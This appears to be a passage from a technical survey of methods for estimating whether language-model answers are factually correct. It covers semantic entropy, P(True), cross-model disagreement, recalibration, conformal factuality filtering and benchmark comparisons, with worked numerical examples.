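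A model's score for an outdated claim can change if the prompt contains the date or a recent document. For example, a model might give a lower P(True) to "Elizabeth II is the monarch" when the prompt mentions the year 2040, because it has learned that reigns end, even if it has no information about her successor. A second model can help detect the error only if its training data is more recent.

Reference answers also go out of date, and then a correct answer counts as an error. When Namjoo and colleagues used a published selection of 100 TruthfulQA questions, they removed four because the answers depended on when the question was asked.

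### Reasoning errors that recur

Suppose a car travels to a town at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h, because it spends longer on the slower leg. A model that averages the two speeds answers 50 every time, and the agreement among its samples shows only that it always uses the same shortcut.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often consistent answers to hard problems are wrong. In a graduate course, 53 participants each drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 samples in total. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of these questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, at 52% compared with 48% for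 GPT-4.1.

On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, so one person's prompt doesn't explain these errors. But some of the reference answers may be wrong. Ding notes that a minority of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

Some of this agreement comes from the position of the options rather than from reasoning. Ding reordered the options for 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of them. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test is therefore an easy way to detect agreement that depends on their position.

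The format of the answer also affects how well agreement between samples warns of error. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1 got only 17% of the problems right, but its most common answer made up 46% of the samples on average. With so many possible answers, wrong answers had more ways to differ, so low agreement gave some warning.

Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its GPQA answers with at least 80% agreement from 39% to 28%. Newer models made the same kind of error in a smaller test, with ten samples on each of 48 questions. In that test, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

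A check can catch a repeated reasoning error if it uses a different method. Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a trip to a town at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h, and it keeps averaging the two speeds to get 50 km/h. If the town is 120 km away, the trip takes two hours out and three hours back, so the average speed is 240/5, or 48 km/h. P(True) can help if the model checks its answer with a method like this, but not if it repeats the shortcut.

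### True answers with low confidence

A model's sampled answers can also disagree when none of them is wrong, because a question may have more than one reading. "When did the film *Titanic* come out?" could refer to a film released in 1953 or one released in 1997. A model that answers 1997 in 70% of samples and 1953 in 30% has a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats, although both dates are correct.

Other questions are clear but have several right answers. When asked to name a country that borders France, a model might answer Spain, Italy, Germany and Belgium equally often. Its semantic entropy would then be 1.39 nats, and each answer would have a share of only 0.25, although all four are correct.

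Answers can also differ in how specific they are, as "Paris" and "France" do in reply to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" Logical graph uncertainty allows for this, but it doesn't help with "Spain" and "Italy", since neither answer implies the other.

P(True) and truth probes avoid all three problems in principle because they score one complete claim at a time, so "Spain borders France" does not have to share probability with "Italy borders France". Dividing each score by the total for rival answers would make the claims share probability again, unless the method allows both to be true. For sampling, a more specific question can show whether answers vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the answer. If the answers agree once the question names the director of *Titanic*, the earlier variation came from the ambiguity.

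Pawar and colleagues tested the methods on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.623. CoCoA, which multiplies the model's uncertainty about one answer by that answer's average difference from the other samples, had the highest score, 0.670. It also scored highest for the other three models. With only 198 questions, these differences are uncertain, and the results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from ambiguity.

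Models can also have low confidence in true answers for reasons other than ambiguity. In both *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and HACK, many correct answers fell below the certainty threshold even though the models had the knowledge to answer the questions.

### Comparing different models

If one model always answers "Sydney", a second model that answers "Canberra" can reveal the error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a score:

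self-disagreement = 1 − (average similarity among the model's own answers)

total uncertainty = 1 − (average similarity between its answers and other models' answers)

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

In the table, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. Each model gives the same answer every time, so its self-disagreement is 0.

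| Question | The model's answer | Other models' answer | Cross-model disagreement | Is the model right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | 1 | No |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Sydney | 0 | No |
| A country that borders France | Spain | Italy | 1 | Yes |

The score catches the error in the first row, misses the shared error in the second and raises a false alarm in the third.

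Hamidieh and colleagues tested cross-model disagreement with five models of seven to nine billion parameters, each from a different developer. They compared two samples from each model with ten samples from a single model, so both approaches used ten samples. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA's multi-step questions. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it detects some confident errors.

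The failures match the last two rows of the table. Hamidieh and colleagues report that the method works best when a question has one correct answer. On AmbigQA, they kept only the 80% of answers with the lowest scores. Accuracy among these was 59.5% with self-disagreement, 53.2% with cross-model disagreement alone and 60.2% with total uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, the same test gave 75% with self-disagreement and 73% with total uncertainty. They attribute the small gains there to the variety of valid answers. Misconceptions that all five models had learned could also explain them, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

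A second model can also score an answer without writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have the second model read the first model's answer and compute its perplexity in a single pass. In one example, Llama 3 8B incorrectly wrote that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability.

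On MMLU, checking answers with a second model gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. On trivia the results were mixed. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Llama 3 8B's answers, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.772, while Llama's own perplexity reached 0.885. The second model did not have to be more capable, since on MMLU the difference in accuracy between the two models had no clear relation to how well the method worked.

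A second model is more useful for catching errors when its mistakes differ from the first model's. In HACK, the errors caused by prompts were mostly specific to one model. Among questions that both models in a pair could answer, the Jaccard similarity of their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16. A second model should therefore expose many errors of this kind.

On multiple-choice exams, errors overlap much more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some of the excess is expected, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same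 architecture on a second leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Ding found a similar overlap between models from different developers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 GPQA questions and chose the same option on 10 of them (71%). The rate expected by chance, allowing for each model's preferred wrong options, was 38%. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figure was 6 out of 12, which is too few to rule out coincidence.

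Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when their errors overlap. Suppose each model is right on 70% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. If they choose the same wrong option a third of the time when both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 3% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.49/0.52, or 0.94. Now suppose the same questions are hard for both models, so that both are right on 60% and both are wrong on 20%, and that they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. They then agree on a wrong answer for 12% of questions, and the probability that a shared answer is right falls to 0.60/0.72, or 0.83.

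Choosing models from different developers should reduce the overlap, but the models may still have learned the same falsehood from the same public text. If every available model answers "Sydney", comparing their answers will not reveal the error, but checking an atlas will.

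## How is a confidence score turned into a probability or a guarantee?

A semantic entropy of 0.82, a CCP of 0.75 and a probe output of 0.8 all help rank claims, but none of them is the share of claims with that score that are true. To find that share, a researcher has to check a sample of claims and label each one true or false. The researcher can then use the labels to recalibrate the score, by fitting a function that converts it to an observed frequency, or to choose a threshold, delete the claims below it, and bound the chance that a false claim survives.

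### Three ways to recalibrate

Suppose a model assigns P(True) values of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 to 100 claims each. People check the claims and find that 30%, 50%, 45% and 80% are true, respectively, so the model is overconfident at every value.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compare several remedies. Two of them work on the logit of the score, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for a score of 0.90. With σ as the sigmoid function, temperature scaling computes

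q = σ(z/T)

and Platt scaling computes

q = σ(az + b)

The constants T, a and b are those that make the observed labels most probable. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases, minimising

Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)², with qᵢ ≥ qⱼ whenever claim i has at least as high a score as claim j

Here yᵢ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. On the 400 claims, the best constants are T = 5.5, a = 0.59 and b = −1.08:

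| Raw score | Share true | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.475 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

For a new claim with a raw score of 0.90, Platt scaling gives σ(0.59 × 2.20 − 1.08), or 0.55. Isotonic regression can't map a higher score to a lower probability, so it pools the 200 claims where accuracy drops from 0.50 to 0.45. Of these, 95 are true, so they all get 0.475.

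Temperature scaling does badly here because dividing z by T never changes its sign, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B stated very high confidence on ARC science questions but had low accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.262, whereas Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Guo and colleagues had found temperature scaling surprisingly effective, but they mostly tested image classifiers with many classes. With 100 classes, a high temperature can lower the top probability almost to 0.01.

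Platt scaling and isotonic regression also work on scores that are not probabilities, such as semantic entropy. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so the coefficient a in Platt scaling would be negative, and isotonic regression would need the score's sign reversed.

The number of labels needed is less clear. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the scikit-learn software library, recommends isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 examples, because it can overfit smaller sets. But Ma, Schell and colleagues found that 50 examples were often enough on maths problems, depending on their difficulty (*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 2026). *Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating the uncertainty of models whose internals are hidden, used about 100 labels on subjects left out of its training. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression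 cut it to 0.080. The labelled claims should always be separate from those used to train the score. A probe does better on its own training data than on new claims, so a map fitted to that data would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

A small sample also makes the recalibrated probability uncertain. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) shows this uncertainty with a Venn–Abers predictor, which runs isotonic regression twice for each new claim, once treating the claim as false and once as true. For a new claim scored 0.98 in the example, the two results are 80/101 and 81/101, or 0.79 and 0.80. With only ten labelled claims at that score, eight of them true, the results would be 8/11 and 9/11, or 0.73 and 0.82. On yes-or-no questions, this method consistently calibrated Llama 2 7B better than temperature scaling did.

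### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, preserve the order of the scores, so they don't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. In *Provable Limits*, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. Sometimes it left only one level, and the scores could no longer be used for ranking.

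Recalibration can't make an uninformative score useful. Platt scaling cut Gemma 3 1B's ECE to 0.030, but its AUROC stayed near 0.5.

The same applies when a score ranks claims well on one collection and badly on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained truth probes on answers to American medical exam questions. The probes' raw outputs were severely miscalibrated, which recalibration can address. But their AUROC fell by 0.21 on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and no increasing function of the score can recover that loss.

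### The same score on easy and hard questions

Even if the ranking stays equally good, a recalibrated probability can become wrong when the questions change. Suppose a method gives a high score to 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, on easy and hard questions alike. Each set contains 100 claims:

| Questions | True claims | False claims | True claims with a high score | False claims with a high score | Share of high-scoring claims that are true |
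|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 20 | 72 | 6 | 0.92 |
| Hard | 30 | 70 | 27 | 21 | 0.56 |
| Both sets together | 110 | 90 | 99 | 27 | 0.79 |

A map fitted on both sets gives every high score a probability of 0.79. This is right for an equal mix of easy and hard questions, but too low for easy questions alone and much too high for hard ones. If users start asking only hard questions, 0.79 is no longer the probability that a high-scoring answer is true. This shift could not be detected from the AUROC, which is 0.80 in each set.

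Statisticians can correct for some shifts. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes two kinds, one of which is label shift. In label shift, the share of true claims changes, but the distribution of scores among true claims stays the same, as does the distribution among false ones. The example is a label shift, so the Bayes correction described earlier for probes works. It changes the odds from 12 to 1 on easy questions to 1.29 to 1 on hard ones, a probability of 0.56. The correction requires an estimate of the new share of true claims.

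Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the chance that a claim is true stays the same for a given kind of question and score. The remedy is to give more weight to labelled claims from questions like the new ones. This fails if the new questions include a subject with no labelled claims to reweight.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones because difficulty lowers their accuracy more than their confidence. A language model would show the same pattern if its confidence were a noisy signal of its accuracy.

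Experiments confirm that a map fitted on one dataset can fail on another. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) fitted maps on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems and tested them on harder competition problems. For a Llama model, the original score had a loss of 0.247. One version of the paper's recalibration method reduced this to 0.235 when fitted on 500 grade-school problems, but increased it to 0.249 when fitted on 1,000. Ma and colleagues found that transfer may also work in only one direction between two datasets.

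Scores differ in how well a threshold set on one dataset works on another. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds meant to catch a target share of Llama 3 8B's wrong trivia answers, then measured the gap between the target and the share actually caught, averaged over all targets. For P(True), the average gap was 0.035 when thresholds were set on other trivia questions and 0.255 when they were set on GSM8K math problems. For semantic entropy, the corresponding gaps were 0.035 and 0.073.

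### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use labelled answers to decide which claims to delete. Their method, conformal factuality, gives a guarantee about the whole answer that remains:

1. Collect n prompts, have the model answer them, split the answers into claims and score each claim.
2. Label the claims. For each answer, record r, the highest score of any false claim. Deleting every claim with a score of r or less would make that answer entirely true.
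3. Choose α, the acceptable chance of error, and sort the n values of r from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new answer, delete the claims at or below the threshold and merge the rest into a text.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose nine labelled answers have r values of 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. For α = 0.2, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.75. If a new answer has claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, the first two remain.

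The new answer also has an r, which is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine labelled answers, its r is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. A false claim survives only if the new r exceeds the eighth labelled value, which means its rank is 9 or 10, and the chance of that is 2 in 10.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random. A poor score leads to more deletions, because false claims often have high scores and push the threshold up.

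Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labels they assigned themselves. They scored each claim mainly by how many of five further samples supported it. Without filtering, about a quarter of the biographies were entirely correct. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, filtering raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, a similar gain required removing about a tenth of the claims.

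The text left after filtering may no longer answer the question. When asked to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, GPT-4 got i⁻²⁵ wrong. The filter removed that step and kept the other two, so the user still had to work out i⁻²⁵.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled and new examples is equally probable. Random draws from one pool of prompts, answered by the same model with the same settings, satisfy this assumption. A change of subject or model can violate it. According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the model's weights (quantization) can also violate it, even if the questions stay the same.

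Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested such changes on models that answer from reference texts. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to Qwen3 4B's answers, the share of entirely true answers could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also broke the guarantee. Adding enough similar false claims to the labelled data restored it but left many more answers empty.

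Some thresholds fail because they are too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took a threshold for accepting whole answers that was set on MMLU-Pro and applied it to the easier ARC questions. With Qwen and Gemma models, the threshold accepted no answers.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over prompts. With equal numbers of answers about inventions and landmarks, a target of 80% is met if 95% of the invention answers and 65% of the landmark answers are entirely true. The guarantee limits how often an answer contains at least one false claim, whether two or twenty claims remain. It does not give any particular claim an 80% chance of being true.

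Empty answers count as successes, since they contain nothing false. If half the answers are empty, an 80% success rate means only 60% of the rest are entirely true. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that are not empty and how often those are correct.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled prompts, but a user normally has just one set. Mohri and Hashimoto found that with 25 labelled prompts per dataset, the success rate varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A larger set would reduce this variation.

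### Adapting the threshold to the prompt

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, published in April, try to make the success rate more even across subjects. They use uncertainty scores, so low values are good. From one set of labelled answers, a small neural network learns to predict a cut-off τ(x) from a vector representing the prompt x. A second set then determines a single number q, and a claim c with uncertainty s(c) remains if

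s(c) / τ(x) ≤ q

If q is 0.5, a prompt with τ = 0.8 keeps claims with uncertainty up to 0.4, while one with τ = 0.4 keeps claims only up to 0.2. The average guarantee holds no matter how badly the network predicts, because q comes from separate data. Better predictions only make the success rate more even.

The tests used 300 texts in each of eight categories: biographies, cities, films, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and events. GPT-4o labelled the claims. CCP identified false claims better than the other five uncertainty scores for all three models, so Rubashevskii and colleagues used it for filtering. The table shows the share of answers with no false claims left after filtering, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The target was 80%.

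| Category | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, one threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Events | 78.0% | 81.5% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| Average distance from 80%, all eight categories | 3.60 points | 0.87 points | 6.45 points | 0.85 points |

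Setting a separate threshold for each category came even closer, with average distances of 0.33 and 0.50 points, but it requires knowing the category of every prompt. The adaptive results also varied more from one split to another, typically by 5 to 6 points instead of 3 to 4. Similar rates across eight broad categories also do not show that rates are similar within each category, for example between famous and obscure landmarks.

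The adaptive method kept only slightly more claims than the single threshold, averaging 3.73 per answer compared with 3.66 for Mistral, and 4.82 compared with 4.64 for Gemma. Depending on the category, both methods deleted between 79% and 92% of all claims. They also deleted 81% to 82% of the correct ones, far more than the loss in the GPT-4 experiments. The models and scores differ, but the strict target probably explains much of the loss in both studies, since a single false claim with low uncertainty is enough to make an answer fail.

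## How well do the methods predict factual accuracy when tested side by side?

Recalibration, claim deletion and any comparison between methods all need labels showing which claims are true. Checking tens of thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so researchers usually use a program to label them. The program's mistakes can change which method scores best.

### Labelling the answers

Many studies of short answers have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that comes from research on summarisation. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision (P) is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, and recall (R) is its length divided by the length of the reference. The score combines them:

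ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

A common rule accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.29 and the rule rejects it. If the reference is instead "The capital is Canberra", the answer "The capital is Sydney" scores 0.75 and the rule accepts it.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared this word-overlap rule with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which decided whether each answer had the same meaning as the reference. Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to questions typed into Google. The published error rates imply that they considered 70 of the answers wrong. Word overlap rejected 167 answers and the judge rejected 91, and each caught 67 of the 70 wrong answers. About a quarter of the judge's rejections were therefore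 mistaken, compared with 60% for word overlap. Both rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of answers, because this sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed.

Labelling mistakes affect AUROC in a predictable way if they are unrelated to the scores being tested. Let A be a method's true AUROC, a the share of rejected answers that really are wrong, and b the share of accepted answers that really are right. Then

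measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.71 given the judge's error rates on the 200 answers, and 0.59 given those of word overlap. Random labeling mistakes thus make a good method look worse. But mistakes that depend on something that also affects the method's scores, such as answer length, can make it look better.

### What better labels changed

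Janiak and colleagues tested six methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three sets of factual questions. The table shows the average AUROC of five of the methods with each kind of label. Eigenscore and effective rank are computed from hidden states. Eigenscore measures how much those states vary among sampled answers.

| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
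|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Semantic entropy ranks first for both models with the judge's labels, but third for Llama and second for Mistral with word overlap. The largest change when the judge replaced word overlap was in perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower value, and the drop from the starting value is 31%. For Llama, three of the five scores in the table improved with the judge's labels, so not every method had benefited from word overlap.

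Length explains much of the difference. Word overlap rejected every answer of more than 100 tokens, right or wrong, so a method could score well by detecting long answers. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC measured with word overlap on the Google questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

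Length remained a good predictor of errors even with the judge's labels. In a second test, with five solved examples in each prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy reached 0.773 and 0.732. Perplexity reached 0.784 for Llama but only 0.635 for Mistral, where it did worse than length. Length may predict errors because a model adds more explanation when it gets a fact wrong, and each addition can contain further mistakes. The judge may also be biased against long answers, which would make length look more predictive than it is. Either way, the results on a task don't justify using a complicated method that predicts errors no better than length does.

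### Sixteen methods on the same answers

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets and four models (two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 14 billion parameters). For each question, they stored one answer, five further samples, the token probabilities and the hidden states, so every method scored the same answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. Supervised probes were trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another 20%, so their results apply to the kinds of question they were trained on.

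On the eight question-answering datasets, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.780 across the four models. P(True) averaged 0.727, perplexity 0.703, SelfCheckGPT's entailment version 0.672, stated confidence 0.645, semantic entropy 0.615 and contrast-consistent search (CCS) 0.573.

The ranking of the methods changed with the task. On maths problems, P(True) and the classifier scored almost the same, at 0.787 and 0.781. On multiple-choice reading questions in many languages, P(True) fell to 0.551, while perplexity scored 0.705. The classifier's scores ranged from 0.633 on news summaries to 0.892 on requests to use software tools.

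Methods with access to more of the model's internals did not reliably score higher. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was 0.661 for methods that use only text, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities, and 0.659 for those that use hidden states. Within the hidden-state group, MIND, a classifier trained on hidden states from text generation, scored 0.755, while CCS scored 0.567.

Two features of the benchmark call for caution. Semantic entropy did much worse than in *The Illusion of Progress*, even on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, where its AUROC on question answering was 0.625 instead of 0.760. Li and colleagues took five samples instead of ten, included multiple-choice questions and left out refusals, which Janiak and colleagues had counted as errors. Any of these differences could have contributed. Also, none of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50, although scores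 no better than guessing should fall slightly below it about half the time. Li and colleagues may have chosen the direction of some scores after seeing the labels, which would make the lowest AUROCs somewhat too high.

### Easy and hard questions in one average

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six methods on 600 answers by four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three methods, including semantic entropy, tended to give right answers the worse scores, so Cherif reversed their scores and disclosed this. Semantic entropy then had an AUROC of 0.527. A user without labelled answers would not have known to reverse the scores.

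The highest AUROC was 0.688, from a method in which the model rates its own claims from 1 to 10. Self-consistency, based on agreement among five samples, came second with 0.638. These figures pool all 600 answers. When Cherif instead computed an AUROC for each combination of model and dataset and averaged them, self-consistency led by 0.686 to 0.627.

Pooling is misleading here because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, 74% of the Google questions and 2.5% of the school science questions. A score based only on which dataset a question comes from would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91, far above all six methods, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any dataset. The average over combinations avoids this problem, but it relies partly on the science questions, which produced only five wrong answers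 in total.

### Combining scores

Repeated errors escape semantic entropy, while token probabilities expose some of them. Pawar and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of evidence, using ten samples for most questions. Their simplest new score, TopK, uses only token probabilities:

TopK = average token entropy + variance of the samples' average log-probabilities

A "gated" method uses semantic entropy when the samples form several meaning clusters and a classifier on token features when they form only one. A "stacked" classifier uses both semantic entropy and token features for every question. Both methods need labelled answers for training, unlike TopK and the existing combined score CoCoA.

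In 26 comparisons covering seven datasets and four models, the stacked classifier had or shared the highest AUROC in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, the gated method in three and a purely semantic score in one. The stacked classifier was within 0.05 of the best method in 20 of the 26. This count uses the best of the classifier's three versions each time, giving it an advantage over TopK, which has only one. The datasets contained 30 to 200 questions, and on each of them the leader's confidence interval overlapped at least one rival's.

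The methods without training labels did better on the newest model, GPT-5.4, where they led or tied for the lead on six of seven datasets, and TopK led on three. OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per token for this model, so the entropy term in TopK was always zero. TopK therefore measured only how much the model's average log-probability varied between samples, yet it scored 0.812 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques, where standard semantic entropy scored 0.500.

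Bakman and colleagues compared 19 methods and found that simply averaging several scores could also improve noticeably on single methods. They also found that one or two typos in the question, or an unrelated conversation before it, made little difference to most scores. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation did more harm, especially to scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores based on agreement among samples were less affected.

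### Languages with less training data

Models answer less accurately in languages that are rare in their training data. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked whether error detection declines as much. They tested SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. They used four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

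On questions about capitals, average accuracy fell by 66%, from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. One classifier's AUROC fell by only 11%, from 0.79 to 0.70. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because guessing gives an accuracy near zero on such questions but an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the AUROC fell by about 30%, which is still much less than accuracy fell.

On multiple-choice science questions, the difference between the declines in accuracy and AUROC nearly disappears. From English to Bengali, accuracy fell from 61% to about 42% (guessing gives 25%) and AUROC fell from 0.80 to about 0.66 (guessing gives 0.5), so both lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. The detectors' robustness may therefore depend on the format of the questions.

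Classifiers did much better when their training data included the language they were tested in. On capitals, a classifier trained and tested in Urdu had an average AUROC of 0.70. One trained on all five languages reached 0.67 in Urdu, while one trained only in English reached about 0.52, barely better than guessing. The classifiers beat the sampling methods in every language, but they needed about 2,000 labelled answers per task to do so.

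Datta and colleagues labelled an answer to a factual question as correct if it contained the reference answer. In manual checks, these labels were right for over 95% of English answers and over 88% of those in other languages. The extra labelling errors could account for some of the lower AUROCs outside English.

### Does more information help?

Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer hidden states. Hidden states determine the token probabilities, which determine the probability of each meaning. Each step can lose information, because different hidden states can produce the same token probabilities, and different distributions over strings can produce the same distribution over meanings. The hidden states therefore contain at least as much information as the token probabilities, which contain at least as much as the probabilities of the meanings.

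Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, adding one kind of information at a time. The first classifier used the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers. The second added token probabilities, the third added hidden states, and the fourth added the separate updates that the model's components make to those states. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROCs were 0.871, 0.884, 0.908 and 0.910. On MMLU, where answers are single letters, they rose only from 0.796 to 0.807. The gains were small, but hidden states helped most on errors that the model made with high confidence, which sampling tends to miss.

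Giving a classifier more information can also lower its score. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.960 when the classifier also received the component updates. The theory concerns what an ideal method could extract, but a real classifier must learn which of thousands of inputs matter from a limited number of examples. Some inputs predict errors only for the questions in the training set. This is one reason a probe can do very well on its own dataset and badly on a new one, as the English classifiers did in Urdu and as probes trained on one subject often do on another. Semantic entropy has no fitted weights, so it cannot overfit in this way, though a threshold chosen for it can still fail on new questions.

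### The families compared

In the table, "extra calls" means additional requests to a language model for each answer, after any training. Ranges from Li and colleagues cover their four models on question answering.

| Method | Access | Extra calls | Truth labels | What it scores | AUROC and source | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0 | No | Answer | 0.67–0.76, Li and colleagues | Unusual wording; confident errors |
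| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | Token probabilities | 0, plus splitting into claims | No | Claim | 0.56–0.71, Fadeeva and colleagues | Falsehoods learned in training |
| Semantic entropy | Text | 5–10 | No | Question | 0.59–0.66, Li and colleagues; 0.71–0.76, *The Illusion of Progress* | Repeated errors |
| Claims checked against samples | Text | About 11 | No | Claim | 0.69–0.77, Bouchard and colleagues | Repeated errors; true but minor facts |
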